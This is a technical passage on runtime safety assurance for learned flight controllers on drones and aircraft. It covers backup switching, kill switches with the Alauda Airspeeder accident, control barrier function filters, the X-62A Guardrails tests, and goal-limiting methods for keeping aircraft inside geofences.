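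They set the random winds so that, without a safeguard, the drone left its box on about a quarter of flights. They then tested the fixed-distance rule with several distances and the learned rule with several penalties for deploying the parachute. For each setting, they plotted how often the parachute opened against how often the drone stayed inside the box. The learned rule did consistently better, but they published the results only as curves, without a table of values, so there is no exact figure for the improvement.

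The result supports including speed and wind in the switching decision, but it doesn't show that learning is necessary, because the study did not compare the learned rule with a computed margin or a forward simulation. A weighted sum suits this backup because a drone that falls for a given time travels sideways in proportion to its speed. It would fit a braking drone less well, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

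The study was also an easy test in two ways. The autopilot was a conventional path follower rather than a learned policy, and the simulated parachute slowed only vertical motion, so the model left out how wind drags a canopy sideways.

### Switching in practice

The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014. It leaves the pilot in control until the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then rolls the wings level, pulls up, and returns control once the flight path is clear of nearby terrain. ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as a worked example of F3269, treating the pilot as the untrusted controller.

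Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot passed out while turning at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 ft above the ground. At the average rate of that fall, it would have fallen 3,000 ft in just over three seconds. The instructor had been ordering the student by radio to recover, but the student couldn't respond. A policy with no input for the fence similarly can't respond to a warning about it.

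The X-62A has flown learned policies with a system that can take control away from them. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s, monitor over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. The Test Pilot School left these trips unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft for machine learning in 2022. The same trips therefore covered agents from all four teams that DARPA (2023) names, although the teams' algorithms differed.

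The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, says all these test flights counted as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says the trips let the team update an agent and fly it again within hours. Neither account gives the number of times an agent set off a trip. The X-62A also has a person in the cockpit as its final backup, an advantage most drones lack. An uncrewed jet such as the XQ-58A can disable its agents automatically but has nobody aboard to take over.

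Loon, Alphabet's former project to provide internet access from stratospheric balloons, reportedly flew a learned controller under fixed safety layers that could override it. The controller steered by choosing when to climb or descend into a different wind. Balloons change height slowly, so these layers had far more time to act than a safeguard on a racing drone or a jet would.

Cofer describes a system that steered an aircraft on the ground by using a neural network to estimate the position of a runway or taxiway centreline from camera images. Three monitors separately estimated the aircraft's distance from the line, one using satellite navigation, one conventional image processing and one inertial sensors. The software used whichever estimate was rated most reliable at the time, and could then command normal speed, slow or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the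 network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway.

To provoke errors, the team trained one network only on morning images and tested it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer does not say whether these runs were in a simulator or on a real aircraft. The demonstration is still the closest of these examples to a geofence, because the limit was a line on the ground and the monitors had to measure position independently of the network.

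### Late, needless and repeated switching

The switch to a backup happens too late if the safety margin leaves out a delay. If the backup takes half a second to start, a drone flying at 15 m/s travels another 7.5 m before it begins to brake. F3269 therefore requires the backup's output to be available as soon as it is selected, which is easiest to achieve by keeping the backup running all the time.

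Needless switching interrupts the task, and people may respond to frequent interruptions by disabling the safeguard or loosening its limits. F3269 recommends specifying an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance.

Returning control to the policy causes a problem if the policy's target lies beyond the fence. The backup stops the drone and brings it back 20 m, and the policy then flies toward the same target again. If this happens every ten seconds and each rescue has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the 360 rescues in an hour carry about a 3.5% chance of a breach. The CAA's earlier containment text allowed no more than 0.1% per flight hour at its lower levels.

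Widening the gap between the points where the backup takes over and where it returns control only slows the cycle. Forward simulation doesn't stop it either, because 20 m inside the fence, the backup can still recover from the policy's next command. Cofer's system allowed a return to normal when the network's input resembled its training data. That test suits a network that fails on unfamiliar input such as afternoon light, but in flight B the policy's observations looked normal all the way across the fence. It is safer for the software to count interventions and, after two or three, leave the backup in control until an operator changes the target. F3269 permits this because it lets the backup keep control indefinitely.

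Finally, the backup may be unsafe in the aircraft's state when it takes over. Suppose an aeroplane stalls at 18 m/s in level flight and its backup is a turn at 45° of bank, which raises the stall speed to 21.4 m/s. If the policy has slowed the aircraft to 20 m/s, the backup turn will stall it. At 30° of bank, the aircraft can just stay above the stall, but its turn radius grows from 41 m to 71 m. The monitor therefore has to determine which turn is available before it can calculate how much room the aircraft needs.

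Testing a backup from calm, level flight would miss this. The test should start from the fastest, slowest and most tilted states in the policy's flight logs, with the policy's last command still taking effect. Even a good recovery from such a state can look alarming. Gray recalls that after a safety trip on the X-62A, "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve.

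### When the backup cannot help

If the backup fails, or the aircraft crosses the geofence anyway, the last resort is to end the flight. On a drone, that usually means cutting power to the motors, with or without a parachute. An onboard device such as NASA's Safeguard can trigger this automatically, and a person on the ground can trigger it by radio. Both methods have to work whether the flight controller is faulty or is running normally but flying the wrong way.

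*Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), an accident report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, shows how easily that independence can be incomplete. The aircraft, a 95 kg, four-rotor scale model of a planned racing aircraft, was radio-controlled and had no learned policy. On 4 July 2019, its operator flew it before about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. Just over a minute after take-off, the remote pilot lost control. A colleague tried the kill switch, but it had no effect.

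The aircraft was designed to hold its last throttle setting and level itself if it lost the radio link. When the link failed, it did this and climbed for more than four minutes to about 8,000 ft, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. Nobody was hurt when the battery ran down and the aircraft fell into a field 40 m from occupied houses and about 700 m outside its operating area.

The kill switch was nominally separate from the flight controller, with its own battery and radio frequency, but the two shared a circuit box. The kill switch worked by opening a relay, an electrically operated switch, in the flight controller's power supply. This would shut down the flight controller, and the motors would stop because they no longer received commands. The relay stayed closed by default, so if the kill switch failed, the aircraft kept flying.

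Nobody would have noticed such a failure because the radio link to the kill switch ran only one way, so the aircraft could not report whether it was still receiving. The switch had worked on the ground before take-off, but around the flying area the team had tested only the flight controller's radio. The circuit box had also been in a hard landing the day before, and the team had moved it to the second aircraft without inspecting the circuit boards.

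The AAIB could not establish exactly why the pilot lost control, partly because the aircraft carried no flight recorder. When investigators reattached the relay and a power lead that had come off the kill switch's circuit board, the switch worked every time. They concluded that the switch could have failed at any point after take-off without anyone knowing. The accident doesn't prove that the shared relay was to blame, but it shows that a separate battery and frequency are not enough if the safeguard can fail undetected.

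The AAIB pointed out that the opposite relay setting would have cut the power if the kill switch failed. It also considered that cutting the power automatically on loss of the radio link would have been safer here, because the ground below the display was clear of people. With either change, however, a minor fault would destroy the aircraft. An operator can reduce this risk by having the ground station send a regular signal and cutting the power only after the signal has been lost for a set time.

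### Where the aircraft comes down

That period of silence has to be short enough for the space available. The Airspeeder's exemption from the normal flying rules limited it to 11 m/s and a height of about 20 m. If it lost power at those limits, it would fall for two seconds and travel 22 m. The display area had a 45 m buffer on the side facing the audience. That left 23 m, so the crew had 2.1 s to react once the aircraft entered the buffer. An automatic cut-off after two seconds of silence would just have fitted within that time.

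The crew's written procedure for a lost signal would almost certainly have taken longer. The pilot was to repeat "dark" over the radio while others checked for people nearby, then try to regain the link, then call "kill", after which a colleague would type a command into a laptop. The aircraft also broke its speed limit, reaching 25 m/s during the display. At that speed and a height of 20 m, it would have travelled 50 m after the power cut, crossing the entire buffer even if the crew had reacted instantly. With a two-second reaction, it would have travelled about 100 m, which is more than the 75 m between the edge of the display area and the viewing platform.

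A heavy aircraft can still kill someone when it falls after the flight is ended. The CAA calculated that the Airspeeder would hit the ground with 18,700 J of energy after falling from 20 m. The AAIB notes that a blunt 5 kg object falling 3 m, with about 140 J, could kill someone.

A parachute reduces that energy but can move the landing point further away. If a 2 kg drone loses power while flying at 15 m/s, 30 m above the ground, and drag is negligible, it falls for 2.5 s, lands 37 m ahead and hits with about 810 J. With a parachute that opens at once and descends at 5 m/s, it takes 6 s to land, and a 10 m/s wind blowing towards the fence carries it about 60 m. It then hits with about 125 J, most of it from the sideways drift. In still air, the same parachute would bring it down almost on the spot with 25 J. An operator who fits a parachute to protect people on the ground may therefore need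 a wider buffer on a windy day than one who only cuts the motors.

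## Correcting the policy's commands as it nears a limit

A *safety filter* adjusts the policy's command only as far as the limit requires. The filter changes nothing while the drone is far from the fence. As the drone gets closer, the filter allows less and less acceleration towards it, until it commands full braking at the last safe point. A system that switches to a backup controller can instead let the drone accelerate towards the fence until that point and then brake as hard as possible.

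### A control barrier function for a wall

Many of these filters use a *control barrier function*, a safety function that may fall quickly while the aircraft has room to spare but must stop falling by the time it reaches zero. The rule is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. If α is 1 per second, h may fall at up to 30 m/s when it is 30 m, at up to 3 m/s when it is 3 m, and not at all at zero. A drone that obeys the rule can approach h = 0 but never pass it.

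Suppose a drone is flying straight at a wall. Its distance from the wall is d, its closing speed is v, its closing acceleration is u (negative when it brakes) and its assured braking is a. The safety function is the earlier one that subtracts the braking distance, h = d − v²/(2a). Since d shrinks at rate v, and v changes at rate u,

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v - \frac{vu}{a}.$$

Putting this into the rule and dividing by v gives

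$$u \le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

A limit on where the drone may be has become a limit on what it may command.

At 15 m/s with 5 m/s² of braking, the drone needs 22.5 m to stop. When it is 30 m from the wall, h is 7.5 m, and with α at 1 per second the bound is 5 × (7.5/15 − 1) = −2.5 m/s², so the drone must use at least half its full braking. If it held its speed, its spare 7.5 m would shrink at 15 m/s, twice as fast as the rule allows, and braking at 2.5 m/s² halves that rate. At 60 m, h is 37.5 m and the bound is +7.5 m/s², so a policy command of 5 m/s² towards the wall passes unchanged.

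If the policy keeps commanding acceleration from the 30 m point onward, the filter brakes harder as the drone nears the wall. One second after that point, the drone is 16.5 m from the wall, has slowed to 11.7 m/s and is braking at 3.8 m/s².

The choice of α determines how early the correction starts. These are the bounds at 15 m/s:

| Distance to the wall | α = 0.5 per second | α = 1 per second | α = 3 per second |
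|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | +1.25 m/s² | +7.5 m/s² | +32.5 m/s² |
| 37.5 m | −2.5 m/s² | 0 | +10 m/s² |
| 30 m | −3.75 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² | +2.5 m/s² |
| 22.5 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

With α at 3 per second, the policy can still accelerate towards the wall when it is 30 m away, but half a second later the filter may have to brake at 3.3 m/s². A large α therefore makes the filter behave much like a switch, while a small one interferes with ordinary flying.

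The formula applies only while the drone is moving toward the wall. If it is moving away, braking distance no longer matters and the software can use h = d, which grows by itself.

### The smallest correction

Many commands may satisfy the bound, so the filter picks the one closest to what the policy asked for:

$$u_{\text{filter}} = \arg\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh_i}{dt} \ge -\alpha h_i \ \text{ for every limit } i,$$

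where u must also be a command the aircraft can carry out. For the drone 30 m from the wall, a request for +4 m/s² becomes −2.5 m/s², and a request for −3 m/s² goes through unchanged. If the policy also asks for 3 m/s² along the wall, the filter leaves that part alone. A switch would have replaced the whole command.

The calculation is small, and Molnar and colleagues reduce it to a formula that the software can evaluate directly when there is one constraint and no cap on the command. They also weight the parts of the command, because a roll rate and an acceleration have different units. The weights affect whether the filter tends to slow an aeroplane down or turn it.

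Hobbs and colleagues give two conditions for such a filter to guarantee safety. Any command that satisfies the constraints must keep the aircraft inside the safe set, and every state in that set must have at least one such command that the aircraft can perform. The wall example meets both conditions. At h = 0 the filter requires 5 m/s² of braking, which is what the drone can deliver, and it never requires more while h is positive.

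### Why distance alone fails

The simpler function h = d gives the filter no way to correct the policy's command. Its rate of change is −v, so the rule becomes v ≤ αd, which doesn't contain the commanded acceleration. At 30 m and 15 m/s, with α at 1 per second, the drone satisfies the rule, and the filter lets the policy keep accelerating. Even if the drone holds a steady 15 m/s, it doesn't break the rule until it is 15 m from the wall, and it needs 22.5 m to stop. No command can satisfy the rule at that instant, because acceleration takes time to change the speed. More powerful motors would not help, as Hobbs and colleagues show with an example in which acceleration has no limit.

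The filter can work from distance alone if the policy commands velocity, because it can then cap v at αd. But the autopilot has to be able to follow the cap. A drone following it brakes at αv, which at 15 m/s and α = 1 per second is 15 m/s², three times what this drone can manage. With α at one third per second, the braking starts at 5 m/s² and the cap takes effect 45 m from the wall.

For acceleration commands, a common remedy is to apply the rule twice. This produces an *extended* barrier function, here d − v/α, whose rate of change does depend on u. The function still does not include the drone's braking limit, so with α at 1 per second it requires the same 15 m/s².

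Lower-level commands require more repetitions of the calculation because they affect the drone's position through more steps. A rotor's torque acts in four steps, changing the drone's rotation rate, then its tilt, then its velocity and finally its position. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) carries the calculation through all four and reports three real flights. The reference path was a straight line 5.5 m long in a netted space with nine cylindrical obstacles. The filter ran on board 250 times a second and steered the drone sideways around obstacles before letting it continue. Motion capture supplied the drone's state, and the controller under the filter was conventional. A policy that commands motors directly, like RAPTOR, would also need a filter that covers all four steps.

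### Turning an aeroplane away from a fence

Molnar and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with a simulated aeroplane flying at about 161 m/s. Their filter could adjust forward acceleration, pitch rate and roll rate. With an extended barrier function, it made the aeroplane slow down and stop in front of the fence, which was mathematically correct but which no aeroplane can do. Forward acceleration and pitch rate change velocity directly, but roll rate acts through the bank angle. The function left out the bank angle, so the filter never used roll.

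Their solution uses a method called *backstepping*. The software first works out a turn rate R_s that would keep the approach safe, then penalises the difference between R_s and the actual turn rate R:

$$h_b = h_e - \frac{(R_s - R)^2}{2\mu},$$

where h_e is the extended barrier function and μ sets the size of the penalty. Turn rate depends on bank angle, so rolling the aircraft now changes h_b and the filter can use it. Since h_b is never larger than h_e, keeping h_b at zero or above keeps the aircraft on the right side of the fence.

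In the main simulation, the aeroplane had to avoid another aircraft and a fence made of two straight lines. It accelerated, climbed and turned left to avoid the other aircraft, then turned right and flew parallel to the fence. The filter kept intervening because the original route lay on the other side of the fence.

Combining the three limits cost some space. The ordinary minimum has a kink wherever the nearest limit changes, which leaves its rate of change undefined there, so Molnar and colleagues used a smooth approximation:

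$$h = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_i e^{-\kappa h_i}.$$

The result is never above the true minimum, but for N limits it can be up to ln(N)/κ below it. With three limits and the study's κ, this error can be as large as 157 m. The error is on the safe side, but a small drone would need a much larger κ for the method to be usable.

A simpler version of the filter chooses a safe velocity from position alone, and the existing autopilot follows it. This version needs no model of the aircraft, but the autopilot must correct its velocity errors faster than the barrier function allows the aircraft to approach the fence. It produced larger control inputs than the backstepping version in the same scenario.

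The study also applied the filter to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in a detailed simulation of the X-62A. The network was flying straight and level towards another aircraft, and the filter steered the jet clear. That run tested only collision avoidance; the geofence results come from the simpler model of motion, with a conventional controller.

### Filters that look ahead

A basic barrier function looks only at the present state, so someone has to build knowledge of the future into h, as the braking distance does. A *predictive safety filter* plans instead. At each step it searches for a sequence of N commands:

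$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_k) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } k, \quad x_N \in S,$$

where x_k is the predicted state after k steps and S is a set already known to be safe, such as hovering inside the fence. The aircraft carries out the first command and the filter plans again. If it ever fails to find a new plan, the previous one still ends in S.

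The condition on the final state is essential when the plan is short. Suppose a filter predicts the drone's path 2 s ahead and checks only that the drone is still inside the fence. At 15 m/s, a drone under full braking covers 20 m in 2 s, so the filter detects no problem until the fence is 20 m away. The drone needs 22.5 m to stop, so it ends up 2.5 m outside.

*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) tests a filter in simulation, with horizons of 1 s and 2 s, on a learned policy that can propose several courses of action at once. In one example, a wall blocked the way, and the unfiltered policy followed the right-hand course it had first favoured and crashed. Making only the smallest correction to a command can leave an aircraft stuck at an obstacle when a quite different command would take it past. The proposed filter addresses this weakness by taking all the policy's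 courses into account.

*Reachability analysis* finds every state from which some maneuver can keep the aircraft within its limits. For the drone flying head-on at the wall, these states are the set h ≥ 0 found above, because full braking stops the drone soonest. In general, a computer has to solve for the set on a grid of states. With 100 values per variable, a grid over distance and speed has 10,000 points, while a grid for an aircraft model with eight variables has 10¹⁶.

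Researchers can train a network to approximate the answer. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) tested one on a real car while a person tried to race it around an oval track. The filter changed the driver's steering request by up to 0.6 radians (34°) and slowed the car before a bend. Each calculation took about 3 ms, within the 20 ms available at 50 steps a second. But an approximation can be wrong in places, so the exact method's guarantee does not automatically apply to it. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by learning the filter's small optimisation problem itself, which has a structure that engineers can verify. It reports much less computation than conventional predictive filters need, but it covers only benchmark tasks and leaves uncertainty and real machines to future work.

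| | Guarantee, if the model is right | Computation in flight | What the engineer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | The aircraft stays in the safe set the engineer found | A formula or a small optimisation | A valid h and a model of how commands change it |
| Predictive filter | The aircraft stays safe once a first plan exists, provided each plan ends in a safe set | An optimisation over the whole plan at every step | A model accurate over the planning horizon, and a safe set to end in |
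| Reachability | The aircraft stays in the largest safe set possible | A look-up, after a very large calculation beforehand | A model with few variables |

*FastBridge* (2026) combines these ideas in a quadrotor filter that predicts its barrier functions at several fixed times ahead and has a verified backup policy to fall back on. Looking ahead also brings torque back into the calculation, because a torque command can't immediately change the drone's clearance or its rate of approach, but it does affect the clearance a moment later.

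### Guardrails on the X-62A

Singletary and colleagues tested their system, Guardrails, in five flights of the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024 and published the results in March 2026. They believe these flights were the first use of a controller based on control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

Guardrails uses the function h_I from the forward simulation of a backup manoeuvre. It does not solve for the smallest correction, because that would require the gradient of h_I, meaning how h_I changes with every variable in the aircraft's state, and this is slow to calculate for a model of this size. Instead, it blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

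$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h_I)}.$$

The engineer chooses β. If h_I were in metres and β were 0.1 per metre, the backup would supply 5% of the command at 30 m, half at 7 m and all of it at zero. If the pilot commanded 3 g at 7 m and the backup commanded 1 g, the aircraft would receive a command for 2 g.

The guarantee holds because the backup has full control at the boundary. Further in, blending can be a poor compromise. If the pilot turns right and the backup turns left, an equal mixture sends the aircraft straight ahead until h_I falls and the backup's share rises. That share depends only on the aircraft's state, so blending dilutes harmless commands as well as dangerous ones. The smallest correction is better in both respects, but blending is much easier to compute. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*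 (2022), Singletary, Swann and colleagues had already used blending to keep a piloted drone inside a geofence at over 100 km/h, with all the calculations running on a 10 g microcontroller.

The jet's backup manoeuvre was a level 180° turn in whichever direction was shorter. The software treated a completed turn as safe because the aircraft would then be flying away from the fence. That assumption is sound for one straight fence, the case the geofence formula describes, but in a closed region the manoeuvre would have to end in something like a loiter.

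The prediction used a simplified model with eight variables: three angles, three position coordinates, roll rate and load factor. It treated the jet as a point, assumed the nose always pointed along the flight path, and left out wind and changes in airspeed.

The flights covered 14 test points, in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits:

- **Load factor.** The permitted range was 0.2 to 4 g, and the pilot pulled much harder than that. Guardrails kept the command within the range, but the measured load factor went past the limits by fractions of a g.
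- **Altitude.** The floor was 18,700 ft and the ceiling 22,700 ft. The pilot pushed against both, and the aircraft stayed between them. The pilot kept partial control throughout.
- **Geofence.** The jet flew straight at the fence, and Guardrails banked it until it was flying parallel. For about 25 s the pilot then rolled hard towards the fence without getting through.
- **Geofence and floor.** The pilot approached both at once, with the nose about 5° down. Guardrails banked the jet to about 60° and pulled up at the same time.
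- **All three limits.** In one test, Guardrails banked the jet to 75°, gave control back when the pilot turned away, and intervened again when the pilot attacked the fence a second time. In another, the pilot made repeated attempts over ten minutes.

Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, and the geofence and altitude limits did hold in their tests. But the load factor exceeded 4 g, and even a slight excess breaches the limit as they set it. This happened because Guardrails enforced the limit by clamping the command. In the model, load factor follows the command with a simple lag and never overshoots, but the real controls were more complicated. A stricter limit on the command would have left room for the overshoot.

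Near the altitude limit, the jet bobbed gently as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Giving the backup more control sooner would have reduced this, but the team wanted the pilot to keep as much authority as possible. Guardrails also intervened relatively far above the floor, which wastes airspace.

The speed losses are more serious for anyone planning to use the method. In some tests the jet slowed rapidly, and Guardrails neither controlled nor predicted its airspeed. A level turn at 75° of bank requires 3.9 g and nearly doubles the stall speed, so an aircraft that keeps slowing in such a turn may be unable to finish it. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which air meets the wing.

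A human pilot flew every test, although Singletary and colleagues present Guardrails as suitable for AI pilots too. A pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding test, but a policy can change its command completely from one step to the next, faster than anyone can move a stick. Fourteen test points are also too few to show that failures are rare. Singletary is the chief executive and co-founder of 3Laws, a company that sells safety technology based on this research, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

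### Learned policies under a filter

In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues tested learned policies in a laboratory. The task was for one spacecraft to fly around another and inspect 99 points on its surface. Small quadrotors in a netted enclosure stood in for the inspecting spacecraft and copied its movements at reduced scale, with 1 m in the laboratory representing 65 m in space in most experiments.

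The team trained 20 policies and chose four for the experiments. The reward counted inspected points and subtracted fuel, and training enforced none of the safety limits. A filter that chose the smallest correction then imposed six barrier functions at deployment. The policies had to stay at least 10 m from the other spacecraft and at most 1,000 m away, slow down as they approached it, and keep below 1 m/s along each of three axes. The collision limit was

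$$\sqrt{2a(r-10)} - v \ge 0,$$

where r is the distance between the spacecraft and v is the closing speed. This is the wall example in another form, since it requires the speed to be low enough to stop in the remaining distance.

In six *open-loop* experiments, the policy and filter received the state of a perfect simulated spacecraft, and the quadrotor followed the simulated path. In three *closed-loop* experiments, the policy and filter received the quadrotor's measured position and velocity. The filter was off in some runs for comparison, and one controller was a conventional one designed to cause a collision. Only one closed-loop experiment combined a learned policy with the filter.

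In the open-loop tests, the filter often slowed one policy down to enforce the speed limits. With the filter, the spacecraft orbited slightly closer in and missed some of the points, but it used less fuel. The conventional controller's commands would have flown the simulated spacecraft into the other one, but the filter held it at 10 m. The real quadrotor drifted past that distance while following the simulated spacecraft, because the filter had no information about the quadrotor's position.

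When the filter received the quadrotor's measured state, the controller designed to collide still took the quadrotor past the 10 m limit, but the quadrotor settled near the boundary and did not collide. The learned policy's commands became jittery as it reacted to noisy measurements. In both closed-loop runs with the learned policy, one with the filter and one without, the quadrotor's path drifted towards the laboratory wall. A separate safeguard, based on how the quadrotor itself flies, had to intervene.

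That laboratory safeguard is the part most relevant to a geofence because it successfully enforced a real limit, a wall the policy had no information about. But the speeds were low, motion capture supplied an accurate position, and the policy directed a simulated spacecraft while a conventional controller flew the quadrotor.

Other experiments put learned policies in more direct control of real drones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (2024) compares using a filter only after training with using it during training too. Its experiments include flights of a small Crazyflie quadrotor on a figure-of-eight path. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) flew a Crazyflie two laps around a similar path in 15 s, with learned controllers that commanded roll and pitch angles. The filter's model matched the real drone much less closely than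 the simulated one, so the filter had to be more cautious. The paper suggests that this moved the filtered flights further from the conditions of unfiltered training. An inaccurate model can therefore weaken the filter's predictions and also take the policy into unfamiliar states.

A policy that has no information about its filter may also stall against the boundary or, as Yang, Werner and colleagues note in *CBF-RL* (2025), fly too cautiously. Fixing either problem usually means changing the policy.

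### What breaks the guarantee

A filter's proof covers a mathematical model, and each way the aircraft differs from that model can use up the margin.

**Wind and model error.** If a gust pushes the drone towards the wall at 1 m/s², its assured braking falls from 5 to 4 m/s², and its stopping distance from 15 m/s grows from 22.5 m to 28.1 m. A drone that the filter has allowed to reach h = 0 will then cross the wall by 5.6 m. As with a fixed margin, the engineer can allow for the worst case in advance. With 1 m/s² of wind built into the calculation, the filter commands 4.5 m/s² of braking at 30 m instead of 2.5 m/s². This is a simple *robust* barrier function, which protects only against disturbances up to the size the engineer assumed. Dunlap and colleagues recommend this kind of correction after their own breaches.

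The formula assumes that the drone responds to commands without delay. When the drone hovers 1 m from the wall, the formula places no limit on its acceleration, because without delay the filter could correct the command a moment later. But if the policy accelerates at 10 m/s² and the correction takes 0.3 s to arrive, the drone will be moving at 3 m/s with 0.55 m left, and it needs 0.9 m to stop. Evaluating h for the state the drone will be in when the command takes effect fixes this. With allowances for the delay and the position error, the filter commands full braking 30 m from the wall when the drone approaches at a steady 15 m/s, which matches the margin calculated earlier.

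**Saturated controls.** A filter's guarantee holds only if the motors can carry out its commands. The wall example is safe in this respect because h includes the assured braking, which the extended barrier function d − v/α does not. The braking must also be available when the filter commands it. If the policy is using most of the thrust to climb, less is left for stopping unless the filter can also reduce the climb.

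Once h is negative, recovery may be impossible. At 15 m/s and h = −2 m, the formula requires 5.7 m/s² of braking. The drone can brake at only 5 m/s², which keeps h at −2 m, so the drone stops 2 m beyond the wall. The spacecraft that settled near its boundary was helped by its low speed.

Barrier functions that each work alone can fail when combined. A drone whose maximum thrust is 1.5 times its weight can brake sideways at 11 m/s² near a wall while holding its height, and can brake a vertical descent at 4.9 m/s² near the floor. An engineer could use these figures to build a valid barrier function for each limit. But if the drone dives towards the foot of the wall, it may need both decelerations at once, which would take thrust of 1.9 times its weight. No command then satisfies both constraints, so the optimisation has no solution.

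Software can respond by relaxing one of the constraints, which gives up the guarantee for that limit, or by switching to a backup manoeuvre, which works only if the aircraft can still complete it. Molnar and colleagues describe it as an open problem to find the general conditions under which combined barrier functions stay valid. For this drone, though, the engineer can divide the thrust beforehand, assuming no more than 5 m/s² of braking for the wall and 4 m/s² for the floor, which the motors can deliver together. At 15 m/s, the margin at the wall must then be 22.5 m instead of about 10 m, even on flights that never go near the floor.

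## Giving the policy the limit through its inputs or retraining

When a policy's target is outside the fence, a safety filter can hold the drone inside while the policy keeps commanding it outwards. Moving the target inside removes that conflict without changing the policy's weights, so it makes sense to try this before retraining.

### Moving the goal

Flight B crossed the fence at x = 50 m because its target was at x = 53 m. Software between the operator and the policy can move any target outside the fence to the nearest point that is a set margin inside it. With a 3 m margin, the target becomes x = 47 m. With the drone hovering at x = 48 m, the policy now receives a Δx of +1 m instead of −5 m and flies the drone 1 m away from the fence.

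A safe target doesn't guarantee a safe flight, because the drone may arrive too fast to stop there. The policy in the earlier example commands an acceleration of 5 tanh(e/4 − s/2) m/s², where e is the distance to the target and s is the speed towards it. If the target is 120 m away and 10 m inside the fence, the drone reaches about 26 m/s and starts to brake 51 m from the target. It needs about 69 m to stop, so it overshoots the target by 18 m and ends up 8 m outside the fence.

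Software can prevent this by limiting the position error that the policy receives. If it caps e at 10 m, the command falls to zero at 5 m/s, so the drone cruises at that speed until it is within 10 m of the target and then stops without overshooting. The flight takes more than 20 s instead of about 10 s, but at 5 m/s the drone needs a margin of only 7 m at the fence. A cap can also keep the input within the training range. The tiny network that steered the drone away from targets 80 m off would command a steady 5.6 m/s towards them if its distance input were capped at 10 m.

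The right cap differs between policies, so an engineer has to measure the speed each cap produces. The software should also shorten the whole error vector, because capping each axis separately changes the vector's direction. A target 80 m ahead and 6 m to the left is about 4° left of straight ahead, but separate 10 m caps would make it appear 31° left. In an L-shaped field, a straight line between two permitted points can cross forbidden ground, so the software has to supply an intermediate goal near the inner corner.

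Changing the goal comes too late for a drone already flying at 15 m/s only 10 m from the fence. It also has no effect on a policy that gets its goal from elsewhere, such as the interceptor that chased whatever its camera detected. Other policies use the goal but can leave the direct route to it. In Chiu, Huang and colleagues' *LEARN* (2025), six small Crazyflie quadrotors flew towards goal points from a simple planner while avoiding obstacles and each other. If two such drones meet near a fence, one may cross it to avoid the other, even though both goals are inside the fence.

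Tayar and colleagues' indoor drone is the closest flown example of a goal limit added after training, but its flights did not test whether momentum could carry it out of its box. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) limited the policy's input. Their software turns the target into a desired velocity of at most 1 m/s horizontally and 0.3 m/s vertically, and lowers the horizontal speed near the target. The policy receives the difference between the desired and actual velocities. A real quadrotor flew with this system, but with the same caps as in training, so the flights don't show how the policy would respond to new ones.

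### Moving the reference only as far as is safe

A fixed cap slows the drone even in the middle of the field. A *reference governor* avoids this by moving the policy's target in steps. If the operator wants the drone at g and its current target is r, the governor sets

$$r_{\text{new}} = r + \kappa\,(g - r)$$

and picks the largest κ between 0 and 1 for which a simulated flight to r_new stays within every limit. If no value above zero passes, the target stays where it is. The previous simulation already showed that a flight to that target is safe, so the drone can always continue with it, provided it was safe to begin with.

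The simulation has to include the policy as well as the aircraft. This is practical for a small network. Simulating RAPTOR for 500 steps with each of ten possible targets would take about 10 million multiplications, which a small onboard computer could do several times a second.

A governor fails if the real drone responds differently from the simulated one. It would not have predicted the oscillation that Bøhn and colleagues found only in real flight. It also can't override a bad command from the policy, since it changes only the target. It is therefore most useful in front of a safety filter, which then has fewer corrections to make.

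### Policies that take the limit as an input

A policy can also learn to respond to a limit that someone sets later. For each training episode, the engineer chooses a different limit c, includes it in the observation and penalises breaches of that particular limit:

$$r_c(x) = r(x) - w\,\mathbf{1}[h_c(x) < 0].$$

Here w is the size of the penalty and h_c is the safety function for limit c. After training, an operator can enter a new value of c without changing the policy's weights.

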